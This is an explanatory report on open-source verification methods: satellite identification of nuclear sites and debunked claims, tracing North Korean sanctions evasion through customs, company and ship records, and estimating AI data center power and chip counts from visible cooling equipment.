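Heinonen had thought a heavy upper floor unusual for a centrifuge plant, but North Korea has now put centrifuges upstairs in a building much like Kangson, which weakens his objection. A two-level layout might also explain the height of the hall, but it does not explain the missing air conditioning units or the absence of cylinder transfers. Kangson is very probably an enrichment plant, though no inspector has been inside to confirm it. Much of analysts' confidence comes from photographs that North Korea chose to release, and Carlin and Hecker suspected that Kim wanted Washington to think he had more than enough nuclear material.

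The plant's output is much less certain than its purpose. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) estimates that the main hall holds 24 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, with 3,936 machines in all. At 4 separative work units (SWU) per machine, this gives 15,744 SWU a year, enough for about 73 kg of highly enriched uranium. A North Korean engineer claimed the 4 SWU figure during Hecker's visit. Lewis and Lair find it consistent with customs data on imported parts and with the look of the machines, but 38 North warned that estimates would be four times too high if the rotors were aluminum rather than a special steel. Lewis and Lair also counted 37 kg a year from the annex, which apparently did not start until January 2026.

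Lewis and Lair offered three scenarios for the new plant at Yongbyon, with 24, 28 and 32 cascades. The IAEA later judged that the building could hold up to 28. This match doesn't clearly confirm their method, because they had fitted their cascades onto a single floor. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports an estimate by VERTIC, a verification group in London, of 90,900 SWU a year for the whole country, nearly 30% more than the highest total in Lewis and Lair's scenarios.

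### Lavizan-3, a false tip

In early 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the group whose tip had led analysts to Natanz, said there was another secret enrichment plant. It said the plant was deep under a site in the Lavizan district of Tehran, where a company called Matiran made passports and identity cards. The group called the site Lavizan-3, and analysts have also called it Matiran. The group released satellite images and a photograph of a vault door that it said was lined with lead to stop radiation leaks.

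Analysts asked how Iran could have built such a plant. Builders on flat ground normally dig an open pit first, as Iran had done at Natanz. Lewis, in *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, found no sign of digging in the many images from 2004 to 2008, when Iran had supposedly built the plant. Analysts also could not find ventilation structures or an electrical substation. Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, added that winter images showed no patches of melted snow where warm air might be escaping from below.

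Baxter also pointed out that more than a dozen images taken over ten years showed no vehicles on the grounds. This argument is weaker because a passport plant needs deliveries too.

Lewis and his colleagues traced the photograph of the door to the door's manufacturer, GMP. The full picture showed windows, which an underground hall would not have, and the analysts used satellite images to match the setting to GMP's warehouse. Baxter explained that lead shielding also made little sense, because uranium mainly gives off alpha particles, which a couple of sheets of paper can stop.

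Lewis said the satellite images raised serious doubts about the claim but did not conclusively disprove it. The strongest evidence came from a recent visitor to the site. In a note introducing Baxter's post, Lewis reported that he had helped track down the visitor, who confirmed that the site made identification documents. The error was in the original tip, and outside analysts caught it. The group's success with Natanz made its new claim worth checking but was not evidence that the claim was true.

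### Al-Hasakah, a textile mill

Outside analysts also corrected official investigators. The Associated Press (2011) reported on November 1 that UN investigators had identified a complex at Al-Hasakah, in Syria, whose buildings closely matched an enrichment plant design that Khan had given Libya. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria* (2011), IAEA experts had noticed the resemblance in aerial photographs from 2009 onward. They had also obtained letters between Khan and a Syrian official, who proposed cooperation after Pakistan's nuclear test in 1998. The Associated Press also reported that the complex now appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant and that investigators had found no sign of nuclear work there.

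On his blog Arms Control Wonk, Lewis (2011) wondered what had first drawn the IAEA to the site, and for the time being treated it as a textile factory. In another post, Lewis (2011) reduced the problem to two questions: did the construction dates fit the history of the spinning mill, and did the buildings have features that pointed to another purpose? Analysts then matched the satellite picture to photographs of a textile factory that East Germany had built.

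A German journalist found the project's chief engineer, Jürgen Grobe. *Engineer: Suspected Syrian Nuke Site Is Textiles* reported the following week that, according to Grobe, workers finished the plant in 1981. That was before Khan is thought to have entered the nuclear black market, and 17 years before the Pakistani test that prompted the letter.

The investigators had matched the complex to a centrifuge plant, but they seem to have given too little weight to how many ordinary factories would also match. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial buildings, of which five enrich uranium, and a visual test picks out all five but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test will flag about 55 buildings, and only one in eleven will be an enrichment plant. These numbers are invented, but any search that looks for something rare by its shape has this problem. An analyst needs separate evidence,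 such as a construction date or an equipment purchase, before relying much on a resemblance.

### 3,000 Chinese warheads

Also in 2011, a group at Georgetown University led by Phillip Karber suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons. Most of the group's research was about China's military tunnels, which reportedly ran for 3,000 miles, but newspapers put the warhead estimate in their headlines.

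Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, tested Karber's figure of 3,000 warheads against China's supply of nuclear material. He calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium, or 3 to 4 kg each, and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium. China had about 1.8 tons of plutonium left for weapons and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. The plutonium would run out first, after 600 warheads at most. For Karber's figure to be right, China would have needed at least five times as much plutonium as estimated. Kristensen himself estimated that China had about 240 warheads.

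Karber asked why China would dig so many tunnels for a few hundred warheads. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) replied that a country afraid of attack might well dig them to protect a small force. Either a large arsenal or a small one could explain the tunnels, so the tunnels alone could not show which China had.

The Georgetown study also misread at least one satellite image. It identified a valley near Kunming as a DF-31 missile base, apparently because of a post on a Chinese military forum. Kristensen laid a picture of a DF-31 launcher over the image at the supposed tunnel entrances and showed that the entrances and roads were too narrow for it. He thought the site looked more like an ammunition depot.

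The warhead numbers came from Chinese blog posts. In *The Sources of Karber's Sources*, Kulacki (2011) traced the posts to an article published in September 1995 in a Hong Kong magazine, *The Trend*, under the pseudonym "Counter Left". Its author seems to have borrowed from a 1986 article by Bradley Hahn, a US Navy officer, in a minor British journal. Hahn had divided China's weapons into 44% bombs, 34% strategic missiles, 20% tactical missiles and 2% mines, and *The Trend* gave 40%, 34%, 25% and 1% for the same categories. A sister magazine published a similar count that month, but it ended in 1985 at 1,245 warheads, while Hahn's had ended in 1986 at about 1,230. Kulacki presented the borrowing as likely rather than proven, but noted that much of Hahn's information was wrong anyway.

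Arms Control Wonk (2011) reported that a post on Usenet, an early internet discussion system, also came between the magazine and the blogs. Karber's research had gone back only as far as the blogs. When he revised his slides, he labeled a figure of 2,350 warheads "PRC ‘95 data" and added another blog post as a source. Kulacki (2011) pointed out in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* that the first sentence of that post credited *The Trend*, the same magazine, so the post was not an independent second source. Space Daily's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* reported that the study's other sources ranged from a manual of China's missile corps to a fictionalized television show.

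The critics were right about 2011 but underestimated how much China's arsenal would grow. Kristensen cited a 2009 US intelligence judgment that China had enough nuclear material for its immediate needs, and took it to mean that no vast expansion was in sight. Ten years later analysts were counting hundreds of new silos, and his team's estimate for 2026 is more than double the one for 2011. The US Defense Intelligence Agency made the opposite mistake in 1984, when it projected that China would have 818 warheads by 1994, which Kristensen notes never happened.

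### How often analysts are right, and what catches mistakes

Famous cases like these don't show how often analysts are wrong. Analysts tend to publish the finds they are surest of, and newspapers cover the dramatic ones. Other people mostly check the claims that seem important, so a wrong guess about an obscure warehouse may never be corrected.

The plants that analysts miss are even harder to count. In 2018 The Diplomat reported that US intelligence had detected a secret third enrichment site in North Korea, besides Kangson and the known plant at Yongbyon. In 2025 Lewis and Lair's table of known facilities still listed only Kangson and Yongbyon. Either outside analysts have failed for years to find a plant, or the intelligence was wrong, and the public record does not show which.

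To test analysts fairly, organizers could show them a mix of unlabeled images of known weapons sites and ordinary factories, ask how likely each one is to be a weapons site, and compare the answers with the truth. Lewis's team put its older images of Kangson on Geo4NonPro, a website where volunteers help analyze satellite images. A crowd can spot details that a small team overlooks, but its accuracy can be measured only at sites whose purpose is already known.

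Outsiders corrected these mistakes mainly because they could look at the same places. Kristensen printed the coordinates of the Kunming valley, so readers could check the width of the roads. The Associated Press named the Syrian town, and analysts identified the mill within about a week. Lewis and Lair published the coordinates of the new Yongbyon building when the IAEA had released no images of it, a year before North Korea showed what was inside.

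It also helped when analysts stated how confident they were. Lewis had said in 2018 that Kangson might not be an enrichment plant, so Heinonen could argue about floors and cooling units without accusing anyone of a false claim. 38 North published Heinonen's dissent in full, with dated images that others could compare with their own.

Public argument brought in people with other skills. During a discussion of Al-Hasakah on Arms Control Wonk, a reader looked up when the spinning mill's web address was registered and found a date in December 2007. Israel had exposed Syria's secret nuclear program that September, so the website might have been a hurried cover story. Lewis ran another search and found a date in January 2007, before the exposure.

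## Tracing sanctions evasion through trade, company and ship records

Analysts looking for sanctions evasion usually start with a company, a ship or a cargo instead of a place. They pull its shipment records, find the owners in company registries, and search for other firms with the same directors, addresses or telephone numbers. They draw the results as a network, then use ship tracks and satellite images of ports to check whether the goods' movements match the paperwork.

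North Korea depends on middlemen abroad to evade sanctions, and governments have often overlooked them. C4ADS's *In China’s Shadow* (2016) cites a 2014 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found that 91% of US sanctions listings against North Korea named targets inside the country. Yet 74% of the 161 people and organizations that the institute linked to evasion were foreign. These middlemen have to register companies, insure ships and move money through banks, and some of those steps leave public records.

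### From a product code to a seized ship

Customs agencies classify goods using the Harmonized System, an international list of numerical codes. Code 8526 covers radar and radio navigation equipment, for example, and 8526.91 covers only the navigation equipment. An analyst with a database of shipment records can list every Chinese company that sent goods under that code to North Korea.

In *Risky Business*, a follow-up report for C4ADS, Thompson (2017) searched for 13 codes that a James Martin Center researcher had picked out as relevant to ballistic missiles. The largest exporter of goods under those codes in his sample was Dandong Dongyuan Industrial, a general trading company that had sent North Korea $790,000 of radio navigation equipment in June 2016.

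Thompson then looked for the people behind the company. China's business registry listed Sun Sidong as its 97% owner. Hong Kong's registry showed that Sun also owned Jieshun Shipping, which a maritime database listed as the sole owner of the cargo ship *Jie Shun* from April 2012 to August 2014. Egypt seized the ship in August 2016 with 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades and parts hidden under 2,300 tons of iron ore. By then it belonged to a company owned by Sun Sihong, a business partner of Sun Sidong who gave an address in the same apartment complex.

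Sun Sidong's company also gave an email address in its annual filing. Only four companies in the Chinese registry used that address. Sun owned two of them, and Chi Yupeng owned the other two, including Dandong Zhicheng Metallic Material, the largest Chinese importer of North Korean coal.

The evidence for each link between the radio equipment, the grenades and the coal is weaker than a network chart makes it look. The product code for the radio equipment also covers car navigation units, and Sun Sidong's company had stopped owning the ship two years before Egypt searched it. Thompson cautioned that the shared email address did not necessarily prove collusion. He found good reasons to investigate Sun, but no record that Sun had shipped weapons.

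A link between companies is stronger evidence when fewer unrelated companies would share it by chance. The table gives examples from the two C4ADS reports, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Link | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | A contact at a shipping firm in Dalian had the same name as a man tied to several North Korean arms shipments | Two people with one name |
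| Same home address | The owners of two Hong Kong companies gave almost identical addresses in Jilin | Relatives or neighbors in separate businesses |
| Same email address | One address for four companies with two owners | A shared bookkeeper |
| Same office address | 76% of the Hong Kong companies with available data used the address of their company secretary | A secretarial firm with many unrelated clients |

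Thompson also used the shipment records to measure how concentrated the trade was. China accounted for about 85% of North Korea's trade in 2016, but only 5,233 Chinese companies traded with North Korea from 2013 to 2016, while 67,163 exported to South Korea in 2016 alone. The ten largest importers of North Korean goods handled just under 30% of China's imports from North Korea in 2016, and one of them, Dandong Zhicheng, handled 9%. Some of the companies also had the same owners. Thompson linked seven leading trading firms through shared directors, shareholders and contact details. Together, they supplied 5.6% of China's exports to North Korea over the four years.

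Thompson concluded that sanctions on a few central firms could disrupt the whole system. Investigators did have a manageable list to work through, but the figures don't show that the central firms were hard to replace, and Thompson described traders who set up new front companies after each exposure. His count of 5,233 companies includes only those that appeared in the records under their own names.

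The US government soon acted against several of the companies he had named. In August 2017 the Treasury sanctioned Dandong Zhicheng and Chi Yupeng, according to Fox Business' *U.S. Sanctions Chinese, Russian Firms for Aiding North Korea*, which cited C4ADS on the company's rank as an importer. The Treasury sanctioned Sun Sidong and Dandong Dongyuan in November, and Fortune (2017) mentioned C4ADS's June report when covering the decision. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Trading, Labor, and Shipping Companies and Vessels* put Dongyuan's exports to North Korea at over $28 million, and Thompson had calculated $28.5 million. Both figures probably come from the same customs data, so the match is not independent confirmation. The announcement also linked Dongyuan to front companies for North Korean weapons organizations, which went beyond Thompson's findings, but it gave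 no evidence for the link.

### Liaoning Hongxiang

For *In China's Shadow*, C4ADS and the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul had worked in the other direction, starting from ships. They looked up the registered owners and managers of 39 vessels that UN investigators and the website NK News had connected to North Korea. Records for only four ships included any information about a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately profits from the ship. The researchers therefore used company registries to find each shipping firm's directors and shareholders, then added the other companies and ships that those people ran. The resulting network included 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies.

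One of the original ships, the *Pole Star*, belonged to "Hong Xiang 66 (HK) Shipping". No Hong Kong company had exactly that name, but the researchers found Hong Xiang 66 (Hong Kong) Shipping and reasonably assumed it was the same firm. Its sole owner was Ma Xiaohong, who chaired the Liaoning Hongxiang Group, a Chinese conglomerate that advertised its business with North Korea.

The researchers then looked up the customs records of the group's main trading company, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development. Between January 2011 and September 2015, it imported $361 million of goods from North Korea and exported $171 million to it. The exports included two shipments of aluminum oxide worth a total of $253,219, about 0.15% of the company's exports to North Korea. Aluminum oxide helps gas centrifuges resist corrosion, but it has many ordinary industrial uses, and C4ADS said it could not definitively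 identify the end user. Most of the trade was in legal goods, and the researchers took care not to accuse the company of a crime.

US prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint against Hongxiang, Ma and three executives on September 26, 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies*. A judge had signed the complaint on August 3. C4ADS has dated its own report to both August and September, so the government's investigation must have been well advanced before the public could read the report. The Justice Department's announcement credited FBI agents and forensic accountants and did not mention C4ADS.

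The complaint was about payments that the researchers had mostly been unable to see. Prosecutors alleged that Hongxiang secretly moved dollars for Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, a North Korean bank under US sanctions since 2009. Thompson later used the court documents to reconstruct how this worked. When a North Korean organization ordered foreign goods, Korea Kwangson asked Hongxiang to pay. Hongxiang passed the order and the money to a front company in a place such as the British Virgin Islands, which paid the supplier, so the supplier's bank saw no North Korean name. Hongxiang and Korea Kwangson each recorded the payment in matching ledgers, which let them settle accounts without sending cash across the border. Thompson thought that Hongxiang's sales of North Korean coal probably refilled the account.

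According to the court documents, at least 22 companies moved nearly $75 million through the US financial system this way. A researcher with customs records could see the coal leaving North Korea and the goods going in, but not that a sanctioned bank was financing the purchases.

A grand jury indicted the company and the same four people in July 2019. Willkie's *Chinese nationals charged with North Korea sanctions evasion* (2019) dates the announcement to July 23. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and Chinese Company Indicted for Conspiracy* describes more than 20 front companies and notes that the charges were only allegations.

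### Comparing two countries' trade figures

A shipment from one country to another should appear in the customs records of both. Analysts compare one country's reported exports with the other's reported imports, a method called *mirror statistics*, and look for goods that disappeared on the way or were described differently on arrival.

Suppose country A reports exporting 1,000 machine tools to country B in one year, at $50,000 each, for a total of $50 million. Country B reports importing only 700 machines from A, worth $37.8 million. The gap is $12.2 million, and it looks as if somebody diverted 300 machines.

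Valuation affects that gap. Exporters usually report the price of goods at the port of departure, while importers often add freight and insurance. Here B has added 8%, valuing each machine at $54,000, so the gap in dollars understates the number of missing machines. Timing can explain 100 of those machines, which left A in December and reached B in January. Another 150 went through B's port to country C, their intended destination. A's customs office recorded the first destination it knew of, and B did not count goods in transit.

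That leaves 50 machines, worth $2.5 million at A's price. A smuggler may have taken them, or a clerk may have entered the wrong product code. An analyst would need the individual shipment records to find out. The method can also miss smuggling completely, because the two countries' figures will agree if the exporter and importer both declare the machines as refrigerators.

North Korea publishes little reliable trade data, so analysts estimate its trade from its partners' records and cannot check those records against North Korea's own. C4ADS instead asked two economists at the Peterson Institute for International Economics to compare the Chinese dataset behind *Risky Business* with other sources. The economists found discrepancies of the kind common in trade data, but none large enough to cast doubt on the analysis. The comparison checked the totals but could not show whether any particular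 shipment contained what its owner had declared.

*In China's Shadow* used a different gap, North Korea's trade deficit, as evidence of hidden income. South Korean statistics put the deficit at $1.3 billion in 2014. Since North Korea could hardly borrow abroad, C4ADS reasoned that it must have had income that did not appear in the trade figures, much of it from overseas networks. That is a sound reason to look for such income, but wages from North Korean workers abroad and foreign aid would also help cover the deficit, so the researchers could not use it to work out how much came from smuggling.

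### Ship tracks and pictures of ports

Researchers can check a network drawn from company records by tracking its ships. C4ADS followed the ships linked to Hongxiang for about 60 days in early 2016, using the AIS signals they broadcast. Nearly all of them sailed regularly between North Korea and northern China, and several stopped at what appeared to be coal terminals. These movements were consistent with the company's customs records, which included $232 million of minerals and other natural resources from 2011 to 2013.

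Many of the ships also stopped transmitting for long periods. C4ADS reasonably wrote that their transmitters might have been inactive, faulty or disabled, since a gap in a track doesn't show why the signal stopped. To learn where a ship went during a gap, analysts need to find it in an image. They can measure its length and compare its deck layout with earlier photographs, then look for the same ship at other ports.

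Researchers at RUSI used this approach to estimate how much oil North Korea was importing. The UN Security Council limits the country's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. For *North Korea's Oil Terminals Come Back to Life*, the researchers used 45 satellite images to identify 23 ships making 36 deliveries to the port of Nampo between May and November 2021. The tankers would have brought about 670,000 barrels if they arrived 90% full, or about 560,000 if they were 75% full. The total would fall below the limit only if the ships were less than about 67% full on average, so the researchers could be fairly confident of a breach without knowing the exact size of any cargo.

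In March 2024, *Blood and Oil*, by Byrne, Byrne and colleagues, reported that North Korean tankers had begun loading oil at a port in Russia's Far East. RUSI did the analysis with the *Financial Times*. The Open Source Centre continued the count with the BBC and published its results that November. It found that 16 tankers had made 43 visits to the port of Vostochny since March and had probably carried away more than a million barrels, according to NK News' *North Korean tankers transport over one million barrels of oil from Russia* (2024).

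AIS data alone would have missed the tankers loading oil. The BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* reports that the tankers reached Vostochny with their transmitters off on all 43 journeys. The researchers found them in satellite images of the terminal and then of four North Korean ports. They also used AIS data and pictures from the maritime patrols that watch for North Korean sanctions violations, according to Maritime Professional's *North Korea Oil Imports from Russia top U.N. Limits* (2024).

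The count of visits is more reliable than the count of barrels, because analysts cannot see inside the tanks. The estimate of a million barrels over 43 visits works out to about 23,000 barrels per visit. But the tankers would have exceeded the yearly limit if they had averaged more than about 11,600 barrels, half the estimated load. The researchers may also have missed visits between satellite passes.

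Watching ports can also miss shipments, because a tanker can load from another ship at sea without visiting a foreign oil terminal. The Treasury's November 2017 announcement included photographs of a North Korean ship attempting to transfer cargo, possibly oil, to or from another vessel at sea. The Security Council had banned such transfers that September.

Cargo on container ships is even harder to identify, because containers look much alike. CSIS examined hundreds of satellite images taken from August 2023 onward and found ships without AIS signals moving between Najin, in North Korea, and the Russian ports of Dunai and Vostochny. It concluded that North Korea was sending Russia large quantities of munitions. The images support the claims about ships and containers. For the contents, CSIS also cited a White House estimate that North Korea had sent more than 10,000 containers of munitions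 or related materials, and an accusation by Ukrainian prosecutors that Russia had fired at least 24 North Korean missiles.

### Western parts in Russian weapons

Investigators can also start at the end of a supply chain, with weapons recovered from the battlefield. *Silicon Lifeline* (Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, RUSI, 2022) examined the components of 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, radios and electronic warfare equipment, that Ukraine had captured or Russia had fired at Ukraine. The researchers identified at least 450 different foreign-made electronic components, and 317 of them, about 70%, appeared to come from US companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022).

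Because the researchers had the weapon, they knew the final user, which they could not have learned from a customs database, and a false description could not have hidden the part from them. The finding also shows that Russia's weapons relied heavily on Western electronics. But the figure counts kinds of component, so it gives little information about how many of each Russia bought or what share of its weapons contained them.

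A manufacturer's mark also doesn't identify the seller. A factory may have lawfully sold a common chip to a distributor, which resold it to another firm, years before it ended up in a missile. Byrne and colleagues describe Russia's dependence as the result of a decades-long modernization program, so some of the parts may have arrived before the relevant restrictions took effect. To find out who broke the rules, if anyone did, investigators have to trace the part back through serial numbers, invoices and shipment records. People tracing restricted AI chips to China face the same problem, but they have no captured weapons to take apart.

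### What the records leave out

The *Jie Shun* left the North Korean port of Nampo on June 16, 2016, and its track shows no stops on the way to the waters off Egypt. An analyst could have followed the whole voyage and still believed that the ship was carrying only iron ore. In 2013, Panama had found two Cuban MiG-21 fighters and other weapons under sugar on the North Korean ship *Chong Chon Gang*. The sugar was real, and according to C4ADS it was payment for an earlier shipment, so there may not even have been a bank transfer to trace. Officials discovered the weapons on both ships by searching them.

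Final users are often just as hard to identify. Egypt found the grenades, but UN investigators had no indication of their destination. Even when the customer is known, it may be impossible to prove what the trade paid for. Singapore prosecuted Chinpo Shipping, which had moved money for North Korean organizations, including the operator of the *Chong Chon Gang*. In May 2017 the High Court upheld the company's conviction for unlicensed money transfers but overturned the one under the sanctions rules, because prosecutors had not proved that the money could reasonably have helped North Korea's nuclear program.

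Analysts' maps are also most detailed where governments publish the most. Of the 248 companies in C4ADS's 2016 network, 160 were in Hong Kong. C4ADS said this was partly because Hong Kong's records were much easier to get than those of other jurisdictions, because companies there had to name their directors and shareholders and file annual returns. A smuggler who used a more secretive jurisdiction might not have appeared on the map. Governments can also stop publishing customs or company data.

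### After the UN panel

Until 2024, a UN Panel of Experts investigated breaches of sanctions on North Korea and reported on them twice a year. Outside researchers depended on it for leads. The panel's list of suspicious ships helped C4ADS build its original sample of 39, and the panel's reports made public what Egypt had found on the *Jie Shun*. William Newcomb, a former panel member who later worked with C4ADS, wrote in the foreword to *Risky Business* that the panel had also used ship data and Hong Kong's business registry to map North Korean networks.

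Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, which expired on April 30, 2024, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). By then, North Korean tankers were loading at Vostochny. When the Open Source Centre published its count that November, the Security Council no longer had a panel to investigate it. The sanctions remain in force and the committee of states that oversees them still exists, though it still had no chair in May 2026.

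Eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to monitor and report violations of sanctions on North Korea. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The team works outside the UN, so Russia cannot veto it. But Russia and China are not members and have less reason to accept its findings than those of a body the Security Council created. North Korea calls the team's activities "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*.

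The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. It found that North Korea had supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million artillery shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. Outside analysts could check part of this by counting ships and containers in satellite images, but they could not confirm the figure of 9 million shells and rockets without knowing what each container held.

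The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's second report, in October 2025, was about North Korean hacking and IT workers abroad. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) describes a January 2026 US update alleging that North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The alleged total is nearly four times the value of the trade that C4ADS traced through Hongxiang over almost five years, and the stolen money would not pass through ports or customs.

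Outside groups have contributed at least some background to the work of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report refers readers to a public CSIS database for a list of North Korean missile launches. Nobody seriously disputes those launches. Outside work could help the team more on disputed claims such as the oil deliveries, because governments often cannot publish their intelligence, while anyone can buy a satellite image of Vostochny and look for the tankers.

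## Estimating the power and computing capacity of an AI data center from outside

Nobody outside an AI data center can count its chips, so Epoch AI starts by counting the outdoor cooling units and estimating how much heat they can remove. This indicates how much electricity the computers can use, and Epoch AI then estimates how many chips that electricity could run. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the group, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they often have little direct information about power, and that cooling is a useful clue to it.

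### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data halls and warehouses both look like large buildings with flat, pale roofs, so Epoch AI looks for three features around the building. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, are boxes in a row along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes generators from cooling units by their lack of fans. The substation connects the site to the grid and, in the United States, usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it.

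An ordinary warehouse has little need for a substation, cooling equipment or backup generators. The Federation of American Scientists treats a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges as a probable warehouse. Factories are harder to rule out, because many have a substation and some cooling. But few would pay for enough generators to run the whole building through a power cut, so an analyst who finds all three features can be fairly confident that the building is a data center.

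Some data centers lack one of the features, or hide it. Substations are often indoors in China, with only the cables showing, and may be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. A substation next to a data hall may also serve other customers. The standard Amazon data center has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI identified Amazon buildings in Mississippi by comparing them with one it already knew in Indiana, much as analysts recognized Chinese silos from the domes at Jilantai. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each cabinet.

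### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. For an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air across coils, the model predicts capacity from the number of fans. A separate model covers cooling towers, which cool water by letting some of it evaporate. The group then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

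Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights. Because of this heat, the cooling system has to remove somewhat more than the IT power, but it should not have to remove more than the site's total power. The overhead therefore lies between 1 and the peak PUE, the ratio of total power capacity to IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information. Companies usually publish an annual average instead, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. The peak is higher because cooling takes more electricity on hot days.

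Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a rare check on the model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the flow of water through the towers, 144,480 gallons a minute, which an analyst can convert into heat using the industry's standard unit, the cooling tower ton:

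- One ton corresponds to 3 gallons a minute, so 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons.
- One ton means removing 15,000 British thermal units of heat an hour, which equals 4,396 watts.
- 48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 million watts, or 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the conversion is a convention that assumes a tower cools its water by about 10°F (5.6°C). A tower that cools its water further removes more heat from the same flow.

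The close match also doesn't show that the model can estimate the IT power. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, a capacity of 210.5 MW would imply 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building and doesn't explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for extreme weather or later expansion. If 79 MW is right, an analyst who assumed that Google needed all the towers would have overstated the IT power by a factor of more than two, even though the model's estimate of the towers' capacity was almost perfect.

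### From megawatts to chips

Once it has a figure for IT power, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips and their combined performance:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = chip quantity × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the maker's rating for the chip alone. The server overhead accounts for the memory, ordinary processors and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which the group sets at 1.14, accounts for the computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the 72-chip cabinet, the two overheads multiply to 1.74. The last number in the second formula is the peak speed of one H100 at 8-bit precision.

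The first building at Stargate Abilene, the Texas data center that OpenAI uses, has 103 MW of IT power. If each chip draws 1,200 watts, the first formula gives 103,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74), or about 49,300 chips. At 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would have the computing capacity of about 125,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 127,000 H100 equivalents for the building and assumes about 50,000 chips.

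Misreading a product name can change an estimate of a site's computing capacity by a factor of two. Nvidia's GB200 is a module that combines two B200 processors, but Epoch AI has found that companies announcing "50,000 GB200" chips usually mean 50,000 B200s. An analyst who took the name literally would count 100,000.

Usually no company has said which chips are inside. The group then looks at its own estimates of which chips the owner had bought by that time, and assumes that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes B200s. This assumption can matter much more than the count of fans. At Omaha, Epoch AI gives every building the same IT power but very different computing capacity:

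| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first with the same amount of electricity, because Google would presumably fill it with newer chips. Google could also replace the chips in the first building without any change visible in satellite images.

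### How accurate the estimates are

For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. An analyst who had only the highest estimate would have arrived at a figure 29% above that. Dividing 147 MW by the 103 MW of IT power gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the default of 1.4.

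In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This confirms Epoch AI's figure but doesn't test its cooling model, because Crusoe, which helped build the site, had already reported 103 MW per building.

Documents can also lead to wrong estimates. A permit for backup generators often indicates the peak power of the whole site, because owners tend to buy enough generators to cover it. But some buy far fewer, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest data centers. A substation's capacity can also be a poor guide to a site's power. Epoch AI judged that a 200 MW substation was enough for Abilene's first two buildings, although it estimated that they could draw 294 MW. The gas turbines on the site may supply the difference.

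Epoch AI describes its model's results as near-perfect in the two cases where it could compare them with the true cooling capacity. Elsewhere it used other reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of those values. It estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it reports 100 MW, the true figure should be between about 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. Product specifications would allow an error of up to a factor of two either way, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

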